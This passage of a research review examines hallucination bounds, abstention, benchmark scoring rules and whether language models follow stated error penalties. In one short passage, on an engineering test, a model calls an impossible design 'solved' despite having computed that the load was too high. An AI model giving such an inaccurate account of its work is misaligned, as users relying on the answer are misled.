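A model can make these errors even when it judges its own chances correctly. The model that picks random dates gives each one a probability of 1/365, which is its true chance of being right. Under Chow's rule, it would abstain on these questions at any threshold above 1/365 and still give the dates it knows. Its errors come from sampling an answer from the distribution instead of using the distribution to decide whether to answer. The preprint accordingly limits its claim that errors are inevitable to base models, which have had only pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable,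 since models can abstain when uncertain.

Real models may not have such clean probabilities, and later training may distort them. But abstaining on every unseen fact is also the best strategy in Jiang's analysis of arbitrary tables with two labels, as long as the threshold is at least 1/2.

### Is calibration the right condition?

Das and Srivastava (2026) find in *Innovation* that a model that still writes new statements can't avoid hallucinations simply by giving up calibration. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. If all the training text is true, a model can produce falsehoods only by innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates will almost always produce some falsehoods, under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

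Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. Each unseen statement then has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − γ,

rate of false statements ≥ (rate of unseen statements) × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 can be true, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new output is false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training text doesn't help unless it makes the model produce new statements less often.

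The result explains why giving everybody the same birthday doesn't help. It also allows for a model that repeats known facts and otherwise abstains, provided that "I don't know" occurs in the training text. However, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because if nearly all unseen statements are false and the model can't tell which are true, most of its new statements must be false. The assumptions fail for a model that can add numbers or draw inferences from what it has read, since many of its new statements will be true.

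Das and Srivastava also connect innovation with the probability of unseen facts in real text, but this part of their result is weak. For a calibrated model, they guarantee only that the rate of new statements is at least the probability of unseen facts divided by K + 1. With K = 1,000 facts and a 20% probability of unseen facts, this is 0.02%. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same two assumptions, this bound doesn't get worse as the training text grows.

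In their main experiment, Das and Srivastava used 2,350 short customer reviews to train simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The share of the models' sentences that were new rose and fell with the share that judges rejected. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether a sentence could be a review, so the experiment measured how often the trained models wrote something incoherent rather than something false.

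### Testing the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns (2025) test this more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They built simple models from film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models predicted each entry only from the one before, so they could combine parts of different records into a false one. They trained each model on 10,000 records and varied how often records were repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

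The slope is half what the singleton rate alone would suggest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns didn't check the inequality itself. Their results support the general relation but aren't enough to determine a model's error rate from its singleton rate.

They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by giving some training examples extra weight. In some cases, adding weight to about 6% of the training records halved the rate at which the models generated false ones. The models became overconfident about the records with extra weight and produced them more often, so they produced new combinations less often.

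Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. In one test with T5-small, 28% of the biographies appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it kept improving slowly in a model trained without the repetition.

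The method didn't always work. For the GPT-2 models, extra repetition at the end of training increased hallucinations, while repetition at the beginning reduced them by 8–10%. The theorem doesn't predict this difference, since miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but not necessarily the actual one. Repetition also changes what a model writes about. A model that writes fewer false biographies because it keeps returning to the same few people may be less useful.

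### Validity and breadth

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced a separate theory of this conflict between making no errors and covering everything that is true, one that doesn't use probabilities. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually showing every one. At each step the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't shown. A string outside the chosen language is an error, and the generator succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

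Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one generator can succeed for every countable list of languages, meaning any list whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because results from the 1960s and 1980s had shown that a learner often can't identify which language the adversary chose.

For example, suppose the possible languages are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks exactly one of them. A generator can always output a number larger than any it has been given. If 1,000 is the missing number, a generator that does this makes no more errors once it has been given a number above 1,000. It never has to identify which number is missing, or whether any is.

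The generator succeeds by leaving out many valid numbers. Suppose that from some point on it must be able to produce every valid number it hasn't seen, and no invalid one. The adversary can show 2, 3, 4 and so on while withholding 1. If the generator never rules out 1, the adversary never shows it, so 1 is invalid and the generator can still produce it. If the generator does rule out 1, the adversary shows it and withholds another unseen number. If this goes on forever, the adversary eventually shows every number, so the generator has repeatedly ruled out valid numbers. Therefore no generator can meet the requirement for every language on the list.

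Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their method's early errors to hallucination. They compare the later shrinking of its range of outputs to mode collapse, in which a generative model fails to produce the full variety of valid outputs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines breadth for generators that learn from random samples. According to Kalai and colleagues, this work shows that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or miss some valid ones.

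The conflict is less severe if the generator needs to cover only part of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei found a method that, for every countable list of candidate languages, makes only finitely many errors and covers at least half of the language. Half is the best possible guarantee because the generator can't output strings that the adversary has already shown, and in the worst case these make up the other half.

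Panigrahi and colleagues let a generator make infinitely many errors but limit how often it makes them. This helps only with uncountable collections of languages. For every error rate above 0 and up to 100%, they construct a collection for which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower one. For some collections, an adversary can prevent a generator from producing any correct string.

They also point out that a low error rate can be misleading if the generator repeats itself. If it outputs each of ten true strings 99 times and each of ten false strings once, its error rate is 1%, but half of its different strings are false. They therefore prove similar results for generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) measures the two sides of the trade-off as precision and recall.

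In these models the generator must keep producing strings and cannot abstain. Adding "I don't know" as a valid string wouldn't be enough, because a generator could then avoid errors forever by repeating it. A useful theory would also have to limit how often the generator abstains on questions it could have answered, just as a selective predictor is judged on both coverage and selective risk.

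## Whether language models follow a stated penalty

A pretrained model could avoid many of its errors by abstaining, and its developers can teach it to do so in later training. Their choice depends partly on which tests they want it to pass. On a test where errors and abstentions both score 0, guessing is the dominant strategy.

Popular tests mostly work this way. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, including SWE-bench for programming and *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nine of them give practically no credit for "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 points and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an abstention may still score lower than a hallucination. *Humanity's Last Exam* also measures calibration,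 but a model that invented every answer and gave each one 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and which model scored higher depended on the penalty for wrong answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. On plain accuracy, o4-mini is therefore ahead. If each wrong answer loses λ points, the scores per 100 questions are 20.6 − 76.8λ for o4-mini and 16.0 − 20.8λ for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini is ahead when λ is above about 0.08. Their summary for general readers gives somewhat different percentages but the same pattern.

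The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions than before, which added only about six correct ones. Its earlier abstentions had therefore been sensible at any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer.

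### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which test questions state how the grader will score errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one, so the same test can reward both correct answers and appropriate abstentions.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each model's average score with and without the check.

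| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

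The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. For GPT-5, the check reduces errors from 44% to 14% of questions and correct answers from 49% to 42%. It prevents about four errors for each correct answer it loses, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

When the rule is stated, the check raises every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. However, at a penalty of 1, the check is worthwhile even when the model isn't told about the penalty, as the second column shows. At a penalty of 0, the instructions forbade abstaining, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore come from choosing between two attempts and don't measure the value of abstaining.

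Stating the rule did affect the models' behavior. At a penalty of 1, it raised all four models' scores even without the check, and Grok 4's score rose the most. Claude Opus 4.5, which had abstained on about a third of the questions, became more accurate when told to guess. As the stated threshold rose, the models abstained more in all cases but one.

The models still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it was told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models ignored the threshold or overestimated their chances.

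### More abstention without following the threshold

Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, separates these explanations in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. To follow the rule, a model must treat abstaining as an option, estimate its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. It could abstain more often without making the comparison.

Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The versions came from three stages of training after pretraining. Moon used 500 factual questions and varied the stated threshold and whether the prompt included an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain." The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. The last three rows show larger models that Moon tested separately.

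| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With the extra line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
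| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. It also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt gave no scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who used the line at only one threshold might see 91% abstention and wrongly conclude that the models were following the rule.

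Other changes of wording also affected abstention rates. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold led to a rate of 55%.

#### Tests of consistency

An evaluator can test whether a model follows the rule without knowing how confident the model is. If the threshold doesn't change the model's beliefs about its chances of being correct, raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. A model that abstains on a question at t = 0.5 but answers it at t = 0.9 is either not following the rule or has changed its beliefs. Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, with the extra line left out, and found them on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the worst version.

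A strict threshold might make a model reconsider its confidence, and random variation could also cause reversals, so we can't conclude that 13.5% of the decisions were wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove compliance either, since a model that always abstains never reverses a decision. With the extra line, the models reversed few decisions, mainly because they abstained on nearly all the questions.

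That could be reasonable if they knew almost none of the answers. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, and when it had to answer those 483, only 32% of its answers were right. But a model with a low average may still have some answers worth giving. Moon also had the models judge their own answers and used labeled examples to correct the resulting probabilities. At t = 0.5, this method identified an average of 46% of questions as worth answering, and 71% of the answers to them were right.

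Moon then gave the models everything they needed to decide, so they did not have to estimate anything. For each of 50 questions, the prompt contained the model's own answer, the probability that it was right, and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a compliant model answers at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9. Moon measured how much more the threshold affected a model's choices in cases like this, where it should change them, than in cases where it should make no difference. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means perfect compliance.

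The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt gave only the numbers, with no question or answer. The models may therefore be able to apply the rule to some extent but fail to do so when the prompt includes a factual question. The results for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 have another possible explanation, since these models gave their own judgment of the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt.

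#### Larger models

These results don't settle how the strongest models behave, because Moon tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded clearly to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But on real questions with the extra line, a higher threshold raised their abstention by only about three points. OLMo 2 32B was the exception to the poor scores, averaging 0.33 at t = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining.

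Moon also summarizes earlier studies of large commercial models, which had mixed results. Kumaran and co-authors found that the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Wu and co-authors found that leading models refused more as the penalty grew, though not as often as they should have. Those models made better choices when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to abstain.

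A newer test, on engineering problems, shows why separating the decision may help. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, asked 12 models about steel beams and spinning disks, some of which would collapse or burst under the stated conditions. The right response to an impossible design is to decline, whatever the penalty. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, although it calculated the collapse load accurately when asked for it separately. In some replies, it stated that the load was too high but still reported the problem as "solved." When the researchers asked only whether new designs were feasible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible one and accepted every valid one.

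Two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original full-answer format, with no false alarms. Developers can evidently train models to reliably decline impossible tasks. Following a threshold is a different skill, because the right response to the same question changes with the penalty.

### A separate check or a better-trained model

A developer can have a separate program decide whether to answer or abstain by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold. The program always follows the threshold, but it needs reliable confidence scores. Moon used P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. After correction with labeled examples from the same set of questions, a threshold on P(True) earned 0.18 points per question at t = 0.5, compared with 0.05 for the prompt with the "I abstain"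 line. At t = 0.75, the difference was too small to establish which was better.

The advantage disappeared when the labels came from easier questions. Moon corrected the probabilities using TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the program answered 29% of questions and scored worse than always abstaining. Correcting on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, but it still beat the prompt at t = 0.5. Relying on the program requires some evidence that the new questions resemble the ones used for calibration, as does relying on the held-out guarantees for confidence scores.

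#### Training a selector

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Juan Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to compare a trained selector with reinforcement learning. For the selector, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a modified copy to predict which answers were correct, using four of the original model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. After calibration on another 500 questions, the system answered only if the predicted probability that its answer was correct was above the threshold.

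They tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 against a P(True) baseline calibrated on the same 500 questions. On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

The selector improved on the baseline in different ways at the two thresholds, which the combined figures don't show. At 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the baseline. At 0.85, the baseline answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% and was wrong on 11.3% of those.

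The selector did less well when Terven and colleagues applied it, without recalibration, to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. The selector averaged −0.012, which was better than the baseline's −0.031 but worse than always abstaining. At t = 0.85, the baseline gave only one answer and scored slightly better than the selector.

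Part of the shortfall may come from the grading, which compared each answer with a list of accepted wordings. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Correcting the grades of the reviewed responses raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the selector did better or worse than always abstaining.

#### Rewarding abstention

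In the reinforcement-learning runs, the model answered or abstained, and training made higher-scoring responses more likely. Terven and colleagues tried four versions, each with three random starting points. Their planned comparisons tested the number of responses per comparison group, the mix of thresholds during training, and a reward that changed with the threshold. None of these changes consistently improved results on TriviaQA. The best version averaged +0.009, compared with +0.024 for the calibrated baseline and +0.042 for the selector.

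However, all four versions trained with reinforcement learning abstained much more than the original model and scored better. The original scored −0.141 when the prompt simply stated the threshold, because it answered 79% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. But the trained versions didn't learn to adjust to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about two points, both in the version whose reward depended on the threshold and in an otherwise identical one whose reward didn't.

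The training method offers a possible explanation. It compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. Suppose the model gives eight answers to one question, two of them right. A right answer earns 1 − t, and the other seven earn an average of 1/7 − t. The difference is

(1 − t) − (1/7 − t) = 6/7

The threshold cancels out of the comparison unless the group contains both answers and abstentions, so a model that rarely abstains gets little information about when it should. Terven and colleagues don't show that this caused their weak results, but any method that uses the same comparison has to overcome this problem.

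TruthRL, an earlier method, assigns separate rewards to correct answers, errors and abstentions, and uses a language model to judge correctness. According to Terven and colleagues, its main experiments keep these rewards fixed, so they train the model for a single threshold. Its data and settings also differ from theirs, so comparing the results directly would be misleading.

A method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, avoids choosing a threshold during training. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

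y − (y − q)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is exactly twice the average score over all thresholds derived earlier for reported probabilities, so it also rewards the most probable answer and an honest confidence. A separate program can then apply whatever threshold the user wants. As with any training reward, the incentive doesn't ensure that the reported confidence stays accurate on a new kind of question.

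Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 the threshold rule directly. The training examples stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 and showed the model which questions to answer at each. Afterwards it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.75 and above, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A second version, trained on four thresholds, was more consistent, answering 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. But how often it abstained still depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75.

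Moon cites work by Mohamadi and co-authors, who trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than a threshold applied from outside the model. Training and storing several models is less convenient than changing one number, but the approach may be practical for an organization that always uses the same penalty.

Models may also contain useful information that they don't act on. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. Just before replying, the models favored answering over abstaining on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers identified a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, that influenced this choice. A simple classifier using the activity of those components chose correctly 12.2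 percentage points more often than the models did. However, the right choice on these questions depends on whether an answer exists, not on whether the model's chance of being right is above a threshold.

### Scores on a test that penalizes errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in law, health, software and other fields. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The models can't search for the answers, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The score is

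100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions)

Abstentions and partly correct answers earn nothing. An error loses as much as a correct answer earns, so λ = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The prompt doesn't state this penalty, so the test measures how well a model's usual level of caution suits the penalty.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the high ranking of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rate, and the high ranking of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to their accuracy.

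The leading scores are now far higher. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. This October 2026 version omits questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. The table compares Fable 5.2 with three models on the original questions, using earlier results from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis' pages for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Subtracting the score from the percentage correct gives the percentage wrong. The last column gives the penalty at which the same answers would score zero.

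| Model | Score | Correct | Wrong | Penalty for a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 6.6 |

Most of this progress comes from knowing more answers. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't get right. This rate was about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus and is about 57% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers because it can answer more questions, not because it abstains on a larger share of those it can't.

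Some models have improved at abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. On the newer questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest, at 8%. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that always abstains would have a rate of 0%.

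The hallucination rate also differs from selective risk, which is only about 13% for Fable 5.2 and is the figure that matters to someone who has received an answer.

The best model at a penalty of 1 may not be the best at a higher one. Fable 5.2 scores 67 at a penalty of 1, but the same answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 at a penalty of 9. A model that got 60% right with a 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on 1.6% of questions and score about 46 at that penalty. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, but the current test can't show whether it would.

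### Would different tests change the models?

Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and the models they release, so a test that rewards guessing can affect all these choices. Kalai and colleagues argue that the main tests should change, because adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while hundreds of others reward guesses. In the SimpleQA experiment, a check that prevented many errors would have lowered the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard.

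An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues gives direct evidence that the scoring rule matters when developers train on it. They trained some models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and others with a penalty for errors, then tested both groups at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B scored −0.133 without the penalty and +0.034 with it. The penalty also improved the scores of two smaller models on TriviaQA, and of all three models on NQ-Open. It reduced bad guesses, but most of the scores were still below zero, which is worse than a model would score by always abstaining.

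Adding a penalty can also change which product a customer chooses. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. Google's system had the highest plain accuracy (96.8%), but OpenAI's came first with a penalty of 4. Any answer to 18 of the questions also counted as an error, because the documents didn't contain the information. The researchers work for the company behind the third system, which came last on both measures.

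Abstaining instead of guessing wrongly can now raise a model's position on a prominent general leaderboard. According to Raschka, who writes about language models, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate.

If the index simply adds the two weighted percentages, a correct answer can lower a model's total. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on nine. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, and the test contributes 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If the model then answers one of the nine correctly, accuracy contributes 8.0, but the hallucination rate rises to 12/20 and the total falls to 10.0. The rate rises because the same 12 errors are divided by a smaller number. Under the plain score, correct answers minus λ times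 wrong ones, an extra correct answer always raises the total.

Penalties also make grading mistakes more serious. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a share e of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. An answer that is right with probability p then gets credit with probability (1 − e)p, so the model should answer only if

p ≥ t/(1 − e)

If the grader rejects 5% of correct answers, a threshold of 0.9 becomes almost 0.95. If it rejects more than 10%, even a model that is certain of its answer does best to abstain. Test designers who want to use severe penalties therefore need very accurate answer keys and graders, or models will learn to withhold answers they know.

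For some tasks, accuracy without a penalty is a sensible measure. If a program can check code or a mathematical proof, a failed attempt may waste only some computing time, and a model that tries ten unlikely approaches can be more useful than one that abstains. This argument doesn't apply when a user has to rely on an answer that nobody has checked.

The hardest objection to open rubrics is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model could learn to follow numerical rules on tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. They note that one advantage of tests without a stated rule is that they could reward a model for recognizing from context how much harm an error would do. The designers of such a test would first have to decide how serious each error is, which is difficult for the same reason that users and developers disagree about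 the right penalty.
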